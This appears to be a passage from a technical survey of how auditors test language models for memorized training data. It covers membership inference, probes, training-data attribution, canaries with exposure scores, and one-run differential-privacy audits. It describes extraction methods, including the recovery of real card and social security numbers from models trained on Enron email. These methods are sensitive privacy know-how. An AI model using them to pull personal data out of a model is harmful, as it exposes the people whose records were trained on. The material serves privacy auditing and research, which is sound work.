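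These models are small by current standards. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used the public training data of OLMo 2 to test attacks that need less computation on models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each of nine kinds of text, they chose members and non-members with similar word frequencies and, where possible, similar dates and quality scores. They excluded a non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. The earlier Pile test had allowed up to 80%, so some of its non-members may have been close to training texts.

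A blind classifier had an average AUC of 50% on the new test, so word choice no longer revealed membership. The best of the 15 attacks that needed no labeled examples was the zlib ratio, one of the oldest and simplest, with an average AUC of 68%. Its average rose from 63% on the 1-billion-parameter model to 72% on the largest. The best of the three attacks that needed labeled examples also averaged 68%.

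These averages combine easy and hard cases. The zlib ratio reached 59% on pretraining text but 78% on text from mid-training, a later stage of training. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the data rather than the stage, since curated math problems were much easier to detect than anything else. When they deliberately mismatched members and non-members, some attacks' AUCs changed by up to 42 percentage points. A tester who gets a high score on unmatched texts therefore can't tell how much of it would remain if the texts were matched.

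### How often a positive result is right

A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if members are rare. Suppose a test identifies 2% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. Among 100,000 candidate texts of which 1,000 are members, it would flag about 20 members and 99 non-members, so only 17% of its positive results would be right. If half the candidates were members, 95% would be right. This percentage is the test's precision:

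$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of candidates that are members, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates.

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) recalculated LiRA's precision with rarer members and changed how the attacker sets the threshold. Earlier evaluations had usually set it using the target's scores on items whose membership was already known, information an outsider would not have. They used the comparison models instead, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. The table shows average precision on classifiers of small photographs.

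| Training method | Half are members (%) | 10% are members (%) | 1% are members (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LiRA setup | 99.9 | 99.5 | 94.7 |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 98.4 | 90.9 | 66.5 |
| The same measures, starting from a pretrained model | 91.5 | 70.8 | 49.1 |

With a threshold fitted to the target, precision was 100% in every case. The threshold from the comparison models transferred poorly to well-trained targets. In the second row, the actual false-positive rate averaged 0.033%, 33 times the intended rate, and varied widely between targets.

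The flagged items also changed from run to run. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the procedure 12 times with the second training method, changing only the random seeds. The runs flagged 4,833 different images in total, but only 367 of these, or 7.6%, were flagged in all 12. Ranking images by their likelihood ratios was more stable than applying a strict cutoff. These experiments used image classifiers and a model of shopping records, so the percentages do not carry over to language models. However, having few members among the tested items reduces precision in the same way for any test.

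### Probes for membership

A membership probe is a classifier that uses a model's activations to distinguish members from non-members. It tests for memorization but is itself a fitted tool, so a high score is open to the same doubts as any other probe result.

Fitting such a probe requires known members, which Liu and colleagues did not have. They therefore collected texts that the target had never seen, labeled a random half as members, and fine-tuned a copy of the target on that half. They fitted a linear probe to the copy's activations and then applied it to the original model. This method assumes that a short round of fine-tuning leaves the same trace as pretraining, an assumption they did not test directly.

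With Pythia 2.8B, the probe reached an AUC of 69.8% on WikiMIA, compared with 65.5% for the best of the scores that take less compute. It did much worse on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with test questions. There, members and non-members came from the same benchmarks and were not split by date. The AUC was 54.0% for medical questions that appeared once in training and 51.9% for common-sense questions that appeared twice.

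The probe was tested on texts it had not been fitted on, so memorization of its fitting texts cannot explain the WikiMIA result. Its fitting labels were random, so it could not have learned to detect dates from them. But Liu and colleagues chose the layer and the fine-tuning learning rate using part of WikiMIA, where date and membership coincide, and this could have favored a probe that responds to a text's age. The fall to 54.0% and 51.9% does not measure this effect alone, because the models, texts and number of exposures also changed.

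### Braun's controls

Braun fits a probe directly to the suspected texts and a reference set, and tries to remove every reason the probe might separate them other than membership in the training data. The reference set must first be exchangeable with the suspected texts. To check this, he fits a blind classifier to features such as word and character patterns and text length, along with scores from another model that has not trained on the texts. The classifier was about 86% accurate on WikiMIA, so he gives no verdict there. On two parts of the Pile, its accuracy was between 49% and 52%.

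The method uses activations from before the model reaches the answer to a test question. A probe that used activations from the answer itself could detect whether the model represents that answer as correct. This would measure the model's ability, which might be high because of contamination or because the question is easy.

The obvious next step is to subtract the blind classifier's accuracy from the probe's. In simulations with no contamination, however, this gave false alarms between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on how many features the blind classifier used. A larger set of features made that classifier less accurate, which made the probe look better. Braun therefore compares the probe's accuracy between layers, using weights $w_\ell$ that add up to zero:

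$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell \big(A_\ell - A_\ell^{\text{placebo}}\big), \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 0$$

Here $A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$. Adding the same amount to every layer's accuracy leaves $T$ unchanged, so the blind classifier's score cancels.

The placebo term corrects for ordinary differences in wording that become easier or harder to detect in deeper layers. To estimate it, Braun takes reference texts he did not use in the main comparison and splits them into two groups by a surface feature. None of these texts is a member, so a probe that separates the groups must be detecting something other than membership. He looks for a split that is about as easy to detect at the embedding layer as the difference between the suspected and reference texts.

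Suppose three layers have weights of −1, 0 and 1. If the main accuracies are 52%, 55% and 56%, and the placebo accuracies are 52%, 53% and 53%, then $T$ is 4 − 1 = 3 percentage points. In one set of simulations without contamination, the placebo correction reduced false alarms from 72% to 5%. Braun requires the reference set to be twice as large as the suspected set, so that the main and placebo comparisons use equal numbers of texts. In one simulation, halving the size of the placebo roughly tripled the false alarms.

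To test whether $T$ is larger than chance would produce, he shuffles the labels and refits the probe many times. Resampling the texts while keeping one fitted probe would ignore the variation that comes from fitting it. He also requires four smaller checks:

- Random labels should give no effect, as in the control tasks used to measure selectivity.
- Random directions in the activations show whether the result comes merely from having many dimensions.
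- Two random halves of the reference set should not differ.
- The result should survive matching the texts by length.

### Why Braun gives no verdict

The best test of this method used a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose creators had inserted a random part of PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical reasoning, into its training data. The remaining questions served as the reference set. Braun tested versions of the model trained on the inserted questions 7 or 50 times, and applied the probe to either the question alone or the full record.

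| Copies in training | Text read | Original p-value | p-value with placebo variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |

The first result would normally count as significant, but the original p-value does not account for uncertainty in the placebo correction, which is an estimate that depends on a random split of the reference texts. Braun repeated the split with eight random seeds and found that the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the statistic under shuffled labels.

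For the significant result, the ratio was 1.31, so adding this variation makes the distribution expected by chance about $\sqrt{1 + 1.31^2} \approx 1.65$ times as wide. A p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a result about 2.4 standard deviations above zero, which falls to about 1.5 with the wider distribution. Braun found roughly the same when he added the variation directly, which raised the p-value to 0.0745.

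The other results also count against a detection. Fifty copies should leave a stronger trace than seven, but neither result for 50 copies was significant. With seven copies, reading only the question gave an effect in the opposite direction, and the full-record result was not significant before the placebo correction. Braun therefore reports no contamination verdict.

Braun doesn't conclude that the model had forgotten the questions, because a linear probe can miss information that a more complex one would find. The method would also miss a sign of familiarity that was equally strong in every layer, since the weights add up to zero. The correction worked well in Braun's simulations, where the surface feature used for the placebo split closely tracked the real differences between texts. In real text, the feature tracked those differences much less closely.

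### Membership is not memorization

Whether a text was in the training data (membership) does not determine whether the model's weights retain it (memorization). A model may have trained on a text and retained almost nothing specific to it. A model that trained on near copies of a text may also reproduce that text even though its exact wording was not in the training data.

Hayes and colleagues compared membership with extraction. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members for one model, 713 were members, but none of these was practical to extract. The easiest had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being produced on each attempt, so a 90% chance of producing it would take about 230,000 attempts.

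LiRA can succeed on such texts, even if the difference is tiny, because it measures the difference relative to the usual variation between models. Suppose training on a text raises a model's token accuracy from 30.0% to 30.5%, and accuracy across otherwise similar models has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The difference is five standard deviations, so membership would be easy to detect, but the counterfactual memorization score would be only 0.005.

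### Supporting a claim made with another tool

Suppose a verbalizer outputs a phone number from a private letter, and a separate membership test indicates that the target trained on the letter. The test result makes it more plausible that the number came from the target, but the target might have retained only the letter's style or opening. If the verbalizer also trained on the letter, the number could have come from the verbalizer instead. The membership result is useful only if the test did not depend on the verbalizer, a classifier with no access to the target could not separate the letter's group from the controls, and the test's precision is acceptable given how rare members are.

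A negative membership result is weak evidence against the verbalizer's finding, since even strong attacks miss most members at low false-positive rates. Knowing for certain that the text was not in the target's training data is much more useful. If someone wrote the letter after the target's training ended and the number had never appeared elsewhere, the target cannot be its source.

Claims about many texts are easier to support than claims about one. Suppose a score has an AUC of only 55%, and its values are normally distributed with equal spread for members and non-members. The score would be nearly useless for deciding whether a single letter was a member. But with 1,000 independent members and 1,000 matched non-members, the gap between the two average scores would be about four standard errors.

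A researcher can also use the suspect tool's own output as a membership score. They fit the tool on texts, only some of which the target trained on, and compare its accuracy on the two groups. The tool has seen both groups, so its own memorization should raise both scores equally. If the scores match, there is no evidence that the target contributed anything. If the tool does better on the target's training texts, the target's training probably explains the difference, provided the texts were assigned at random. The public Hubble models suit this test because the texts inserted into their training data were randomly assigned.

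## Testing the model by data attribution

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. It can therefore be used to test whether a model got a particular phone number from a private letter, while a membership test can indicate only that the model trained on the letter.

Attribution methods are also analysis tools, though, and most store the training data in some form. They typically search an index with one entry per document and rank the documents by score, so some document always comes first, even if the model guessed the number or copied it from the prompt.

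### Leaving an example out

Attribution methods try to estimate how an output would change if training had left out one example. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the influence of an example $z$ as

$$\operatorname{Inf}(z) = m(\theta(D)) - m(\theta(D \setminus z))$$

Here $\theta(D)$ is the set of weights produced by training on dataset $D$, and $m$ is any measurement of the model, such as the probability it gives to the phone number. If $m$ measures performance on $z$ itself, averaging over training runs gives the counterfactual memorization score.

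Both terms vary from run to run, because training starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. Researchers usually average over runs, but an average can hide an effect. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal barely moved the average prediction but made predictions differ much more between runs.

The most direct way to estimate a training example's influence is to retrain the model on subsets of the data. Feldman and Zhang did this to measure memorization, and used the same models to estimate the influence of every training image on every test image. Retraining on that scale takes far too much compute for a large language model, so most attribution methods work from a single trained model.

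### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that avoids retraining. They calculate how the trained weights would respond to a tiny change in one example's weight in the training loss, then extrapolate to removing it. For $n$ training examples, the predicted change in the loss on a test example is

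$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ measures how the loss on $z$ changes with each weight, and the Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. An example gets a high score if its gradient points in a similar direction to the test example's, especially along directions that the other training data constrain only weakly.

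A regression with one weight is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the model is $\hat{y} = \theta x$, the loss is half the squared error, and the data are two copies of (1, 1) plus the points (2, 2) and (2, 7). The best slope is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2} = \frac{20}{10} = 2$$

The Hessian is 10/4 = 2.5. At (2, 7) the gradient is −2 × (7 − 4) = −6, so the estimated change in the slope from removing that point is (1/4) × (−6)/2.5 = −0.6. Refitting without it gives a slope of 6/6 = 1, so the exact change is −1.

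| Example left out | Exact change in slope | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of (1, 1) | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| (2, 2) | +0.67 | +0.40 |
| (2, 7) | −1.00 | −0.60 |

The estimates have the right signs and order, but they are too small. In this regression, the exact change equals the estimate divided by $1 - h$, where $h = x^2 / \sum x^2$ is the example's leverage. Leverage is 0.1 for each copy of (1, 1) and 0.4 for the other two points. With thousands of ordinary examples, leverage would be close to zero and the two columns would agree. But high leverage means the fit at a point depends heavily on that point, which is close to what memorization means, so the approximation is worst for the examples a memorization test is meant to find.

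Koh and Liang found that influence estimates closely matched leave-one-out retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, a 2020 paper on image classifiers, reports that the estimates were fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for deep networks such as ResNet-50. Accuracy also depended on the network's width and on which test images the researchers chose.

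Part of the disagreement concerns what influence functions should predict. To test them on a small image network, Koh and Liang removed each example and continued training from the existing weights rather than from scratch. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) cautions that such a test may partly measure the effect of the extra training. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) proposes that influence functions should predict a local adjustment to the trained network instead of the result of a fresh training run. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction between local and global change. An influence function can therefore predict the local adjustment accurately but mispredict the effect of retraining.

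### Scaling up to language models

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries, so nobody can compute it in full. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies EK-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer separately, to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The paper validates the estimates against the local adjustment, not against retraining.

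*TRAK* (2023) shrinks the gradients instead. It multiplies each gradient $g$ by a random matrix $P$ to get a much shorter vector $\phi = P^\top g$, then scores all the training examples at once:

$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \Phi^\top Q$$

Each row of $\Phi$ is the shortened gradient of one training example, and $\Phi^\top \Phi$ replaces the Hessian. $Q$ weights each example by how far the model is from predicting it with certainty.

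Damping in EK-FAC can hide memorization. Damping adds a constant to the curvature to keep the inverse from becoming too large. The 2023 study sets this constant to a tenth of the layer's average curvature. If a layer has two directions with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the undamped inverse gives the flatter direction 100 times as much weight as the other. Damping adds about 0.05 to each curvature, which reduces the ratio to about 17. Flat directions are those that few training examples constrain, so damping tends to understate the influence of unusual text.

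Random projection can also hide memorization. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows, under simplifying assumptions, that projecting from $d$ dimensions to $k$ shrinks an example's influence on itself by a factor of about $k/d$. Chance overlap between unrelated examples shrinks less, so when $k$ is small enough, a memorized example looks like any other.

### How attribution names the wrong source

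The usual training loss also makes memorized text harder to find. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loss gradient for a token contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that token. At $p = 0.5$ the factor is 0.5, and at $p = 0.999$ it is 0.001. A model predicts memorized text with confidence, so such text has almost no gradient. In theory the inverse Hessian can compensate, because curvature also shrinks as confidence grows, but damping limits this compensation.

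Text that the model predicts badly has large gradients, which can put it near the top of the ranking for many unrelated outputs. TrackStar, the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), therefore scales every gradient to the same length. The paper also reports that an older method, TRAK, did far worse with a larger index. In finding sentences that state a given fact, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first, fell from 0.401 with 300 distractors to 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues blame this mostly on the lack of scaling in TRAK and on the way it calculates gradients for whole passages.

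Some earlier studies of large models indexed only a small sample of the pretraining corpus. If an index holds a random 1% of the documents, a particular letter has a 99% chance of being absent, in which case the method will attribute the output to other documents.

Similar text can mislead attribution even when the index is complete. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned models on the mixture. They then added conversations in which the model safely refused similar requests. LESS, a method that compares gradient directions, was partly responding to the style of the requests, and its detection score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.627 to 0.372. The score of the best text classifier, which does not use the target model, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

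Random variation adds further errors. Researchers often grade attribution methods by training models on random subsets of the data and checking whether the summed scores of each subset predict the model's output. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how retraining noise lowers the resulting correlation:

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}$$

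Here $R$ is the number of training runs per subset, and $\lambda$ is the variance due to random seeds divided by the variance due to the data. They measured a typical $\lambda$ of 3.43 for an image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. With one run per subset, a perfect method would score only 0.48 on the image classifier and 0.85 on GPT-2. Removing one document changes a model much less than swapping whole subsets, while the noise stays about the same. The attribution scores are also noisy, since they depend on the checkpoint and the random projection.

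In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that attribution scores from untrained networks still helped predict the effects of training data. They present this as a way to save computation, but it is a warning for auditors, because such scores can reflect only the texts and the architecture. They also note that the subset test cannot evaluate attribution for one particular checkpoint, since it measures the average effect of training on the data. A method can therefore pass the test without describing the model under audit.

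### Planted facts

Researchers can test an attribution method by teaching a model invented facts that appear only in known documents. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about 50 invented functions, each of which always returns the same value. They varied the number of documents per function from 1 to 50, then asked the model for a function's output in a format that none of these documents used. For each question, they measured what share of the $N$ documents about that function were among the $N$ documents ranked highest by the attribution method.

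With one document per function, TRAK found about 90% of the sources and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 documents per function, TRAK found under 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions reduced TRAK's figure to nearly zero. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

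The evidence in each document was concentrated in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document obscured it. Yu and colleagues removed the $1 - p$ factor and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with distractors, these changes raised the share of sources found by a simple gradient comparison from 1% to 100%. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, had found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, and doubted that changes in a model's weights track changes in its behavior. The newer result suggests that at least some failures come from the scoring.

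Jiao and colleagues planted false facts by consistently replacing one answer with another, such as "Italy" with "Canada". This breaks the overlap in wording that helps keyword search methods such as BM25. On Llama 3.1 8B, comparing gradient directions found 62.6% of the planted examples within the top 50 results, while BM25 found 31.3%.

Some attribution methods are trained on examples of outputs and their sources. *DataDignity* (2026) trains such a method for models trained on fabricated encyclopedia articles, and excludes 20% of the articles from the method's training data. As with probes, the method can't identify these held-out sources by memorizing its training examples.

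### Finding the text and finding the cause

A document can state a fact without being the reason the model knows it. Jiao and colleagues showed this on FTRACE, a benchmark that labels the training sentences supporting each fact. They first measured how many of the labeled sentences each method found. Then they removed each method's ten highest-ranked examples, retrained the model, and asked about facts the original model had always got right. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

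| Method | Labeled sentences found (%) | Facts still right after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 86.6 | 39.3 |
| Similarity of activations | 37.0 | 40.0 |
| LESS | 3.6 | 29.3 |

LESS found almost none of the labeled sentences, yet removing the examples it chose did the most damage. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. Chang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with an 8-billion-parameter model and its full pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that affected the model's prediction. Many of the passages that affected the prediction never mentioned the fact, and some only reinforced a common answer or a link between a kind of name and a country.

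For the planted false facts, removing the top ten examples per answer cut the rate of false answers on Llama 3.1 8B from 100% to 27.3% using BM25 to select the examples, and to 1.0% using a comparison of gradient directions. The gap between these results is good evidence for the gradient method. The drop from 100% is weaker evidence, because the researchers tested only questions that the original model had always answered with the planted fact. A model retrained with nothing removed would probably also have answered some of them differently. The comparison did not include removing random examples, which would have shown how many.

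*LoRIF* (2026) tested attribution to single examples by training GPT-2 on 1,024 passages and on 50 versions of that set, each missing one randomly chosen passage. Repeating this with 50 random seeds took 2,550 training runs. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing a passage averaged 0.40 for the paper's method and 0.36 for an older one. In a second test, removing the 128 passages ranked highest for a query from the full training set of 232,585 raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 0.87, while removing the 128 lowest-ranked lowered it by 0.07. Both models were trained for the same number of steps, so the difference came from which passages were removed. These results favor using attribution to identify a group of passages that likely influenced the model over using it to show that a single passage did.

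Yu and colleagues repeated the removal test on FTRACE with eight retraining seeds. At the largest removal, dropping the $1 - p$ factor increased the loss of accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Applying both of their changes increased the loss from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

### Shortcuts that avoid retraining

Because retraining takes a lot of compute, many studies use a tail patch, which means training the finished model for one more step on the highest-ranked documents and measuring how the probability of the output changes. *LoRIF* found that, on GPT-2, methods with better tail-patch scores also predicted subset retraining better. But a tail patch measures the effect of training on a document now, which may differ from the document's effect during the original training. A letter containing the phone number would probably raise the number's probability even if the model had never trained on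 that letter.

Tail-patch results need a random baseline because random documents can also have large effects. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on old books and measured tail-patch changes in either direction. Twenty random passages changed the likelihood of a generated sentence by 43%. TrackStar's top 20 changed it by 61%, only 18 percentage points more, while the top 20 from the researchers' own method changed it by 471%.

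Another shortcut continues training from the final weights while canceling one example's contribution to the loss. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) corrects for the extra training by subtracting the change caused by further training on the full dataset. The method suits an auditor who has the model but cannot repeat its training. However, it may miss memorization if the further training is too short to erase it.

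### Searching the corpus

Text search is used to answer a simpler question than attribution. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's output back to trillions of training tokens by finding the longest word-for-word matches, then ranks the documents containing them with BM25. It uses a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the corpus, so the number of lookup steps grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size and is about 40 for a trillion tokens.

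A match proves that the words were in the training data, which no gradient score can do, but it doesn't show that they influenced the output. The search doesn't use the model's weights, so it would return the same document if the model had retained nothing from it, or if a person had typed the output.

A failed search is inconclusive, as the fine-tuning experiment with damaged copies showed. Renaming variables can also make a search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did much worse than a competing method on code passages longer than 15 tokens whose variables had been renamed. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share.

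### A removal test with controls

Suppose a model correctly names the employer of a private letter's writer, and an attribution method ranks the letter first. An auditor can test that result in five steps:

1. Search the corpus for the letter and its near copies, and check that the attribution index contains them.
2. Run BM25 with the same question and output. If it ranks the documents in nearly the same order, attribution has added little beyond shared wording.
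3. Add matched non-members to the index. Gradient methods can score any text, so if letters that the model never trained on rank as high as the suspected one, the score reflects resemblance.
4. Repeat the attribution on a network with random weights and on checkpoints from other training seeds. The letter should lose its place on the random network and keep it on the others.
5. Remove the top-ranked documents, retrain or fine-tune again, and compare the result with removing equally many random documents and equally many similar documents that ranked low.

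Only the last step measures an effect on the model. The table gives invented results for two cases, each averaged over several training runs.

| Removed before retraining | Probability of the employer's name, case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 random documents | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 20 similar documents that ranked low | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 20 top-ranked documents | 0.12 | 0.30 |

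In case A, removing the top-ranked documents causes a fall 0.65 larger than removing similar documents does. If the letter and its copies are the only documents among the 20 that name the employer, the model very probably memorized the name from them. Removing only the letter and its copies would confirm this. In case B, removing similar documents causes just as large a fall, so the attribution method did not single out the documents the model used. The model may have inferred the employer from many texts about the same town or profession.

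The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If the probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an effect of 0.05 would need about 72 runs per condition to reach three standard errors. An effect of 0.65 would be clear after a few runs, which is a practical reason to remove a letter together with all its near copies.

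## Reaching a verdict in a privacy audit

A privacy auditor has to decide whether someone could recover personal data from a model, from an analysis tool fitted on that data, from both or from neither. The remedy depends on the answer. If a customer's record can be recovered only from a sparse autoencoder, retraining the model without the record will not remove it from the autoencoder.

The auditor rarely knows how well the model would have predicted a real record without training on it. A developer can remove much of this uncertainty by planting artificial records before training.

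### Canaries and exposure

In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in the training data of a small language model. They had drawn the nine digits at random, so the model could not have inferred them from other text. After training the model, they ranked all one billion possible versions of the sentence by the probability the model assigned to each, and the planted version came first.

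They call such a sentence a canary, and measure its memorization by its exposure:

$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s)$$

Here $R$ is the set of possible secrets. If there are a billion of them, the secret ranked first has an exposure of about 29.9, and the one ranked 1,000th has an exposure of 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9. Each additional point halves the number of guesses needed by an attacker who follows the model's ranking. If the model has memorized nothing, every rank is equally likely and the median exposure is 1. The secrets that were not chosen are ideal matched non-members, because only chance determined which one went into the training data.

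High exposure doesn't guarantee that the model will output the secret. The planted number began with 2, but the model's most probable first digit was 0, so greedy decoding would have missed it. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search algorithm that explores the most probable sequences first. For nine-digit canaries, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. Estimates can exceed the true maximum of 29.9 because they come from a curve fitted to a sample of the alternatives. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants secret codes in fine-tuning data, therefore measures recovery separately from exposure.

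Exposure also depends on the number of possible secrets. In models trained on the emails of individual Enron employees, the search recovered three of ten real credit card and social security numbers. It found a social security number with an exposure of 32 but missed a card number with an exposure of 36, because card numbers have far more possible values.

### Auditing differential privacy in one training run

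Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the result of training. A training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and any set of outcomes $E$,

$$P[A(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in E] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ give stronger protection. Developers usually achieve them by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding noise. A mathematical proof gives an upper bound on $\varepsilon$, while an audit gives a lower bound by measuring actual leakage. If the audit's lower bound is above the proven upper bound, the proof or the code probably contains an error.

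The proven limit can be far too pessimistic. Carlini and colleagues trained a model with so little noise that $\varepsilon$ was a billion, which guarantees nothing in practice. A canary's exposure was still only 2.8. Without differential privacy, it was 31.0, and they could extract the canary.

Earlier audits trained hundreds of models to estimate $\varepsilon$. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, need only one:

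1. Prepare many canaries, and flip a coin for each to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score each canary, for example by the model's loss on it.
4. Guess that the canaries with the strongest signs of training were included and those with the weakest were not. Skip the uncertain ones.
5. Count the correct guesses.

If $\delta = 0$, each guess has at most an $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ chance of being right, which is 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$. If the auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right, $\varepsilon$ is at least about 1.6 with 95% confidence. Getting 900 of 1,000 right would raise this lower bound to about 2.0.

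Because an independent coin flip decides whether each canary is included in training, one run with many canaries provides nearly as much evidence as many runs with one canary each. Random inclusion also makes the included and excluded canaries exchangeable, unlike the two groups in WikiMIA. An auditor who receives a finished model can't get these benefits, because the coin flips have to happen before training.

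Steinke and colleagues audited a classifier of small photographs whose $\varepsilon$ had a proven upper limit of 4. With access to the weights throughout training, they measured an $\varepsilon$ of at least 1.8. *UniAud* (2025) warns that one-run audits without such access give much looser estimates and may understate the risk. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) uses the plain loss because LiRA's comparison models would require more training runs.

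The secret in a canary also has to be hard to guess. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) shows that if an attacker could guess a secret with probability $\kappa$ before seeing the model, differential privacy with $\delta = 0$ limits their chance of recovering it to $e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and ten equally likely favorite foods, that limit is 74%, so recovering someone's favorite food would not contradict the guarantee. For a random nine-digit number, the limit is less than one in 100 million.

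Random numbers are hard to guess, but they don't resemble most private text. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had the open model Gemma 3 12B write artificial emails to use as canaries, at a raised temperature, which makes word choice more random. They then fine-tuned the model on Enron emails with 3,000 of these canaries planted ten times each, and held out another 3,000 for comparison.

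Membership inference worked best on canaries generated at high temperatures, which looked almost like random text at the highest setting. The model was better at completing the endings of canaries generated at moderate temperatures. An audit that uses only one kind of canary may therefore understate either the risk of membership inference or the risk that the model reproduces its training text.

### When measures give different verdicts

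The choice of measure can change the verdict even for the same canaries and model. In *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026) taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 20 text canaries and 20 image canaries. They then fine-tuned it on data without the canaries and checked whether its memory of them had changed. The table shows three cases in which the measures disagreed. A positive change in error suggests forgetting.

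| Canaries and later training | Change in error, first 20 tokens | Change in error, secret only | Recalled exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-learned text, then screenshot tasks | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 88 |
| Well-learned text, then refusals of harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100 |
| Poorly learned images, then screenshot tasks | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0 |

In the first case, the damage was to the last token of the secret, which was outside the 20-token window. The model failed to recall the canary in 7 of 60 tests, but in only 2 when given 16 attempts per test. In the second case, about 99% of the increase came from the ordinary words before the secret. In the third, the error on the whole secret rose and the model recalled no canary, even though its memory seemed to be recovering.

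Fan and colleagues selected these cases after seeing the results, and used only three random seeds. The three patterns did not appear in two smaller models in the corresponding settings. Across all 34 settings in the main experiment, the two error measures correlated at 0.82, so such disagreements may be uncommon, but an auditor can easily guard against them by scoring the whole secret separately from the surrounding text and allowing several attempts at recall. Comparing the true secret with false ones in the same format would also help show whether the model had learned the secret or only the format.

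Some disagreements between memorization measures are unavoidable because the measures capture different properties. Che and colleagues prove that a model can have a high counterfactual memorization score on a text that nobody can extract. They also construct a model that outputs a secret when prompted for it, even though its predictions along the original document show no sign that it was trained on that document. They also prove that querying one released model is not enough, in general, to estimate counterfactual memorization.

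Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, describe a software framework from Meta that runs several tests on a model and analyzes the results in a common format. It supports membership inference, extraction and one-run audits. It can also convert a membership test's error rates into an estimate of $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

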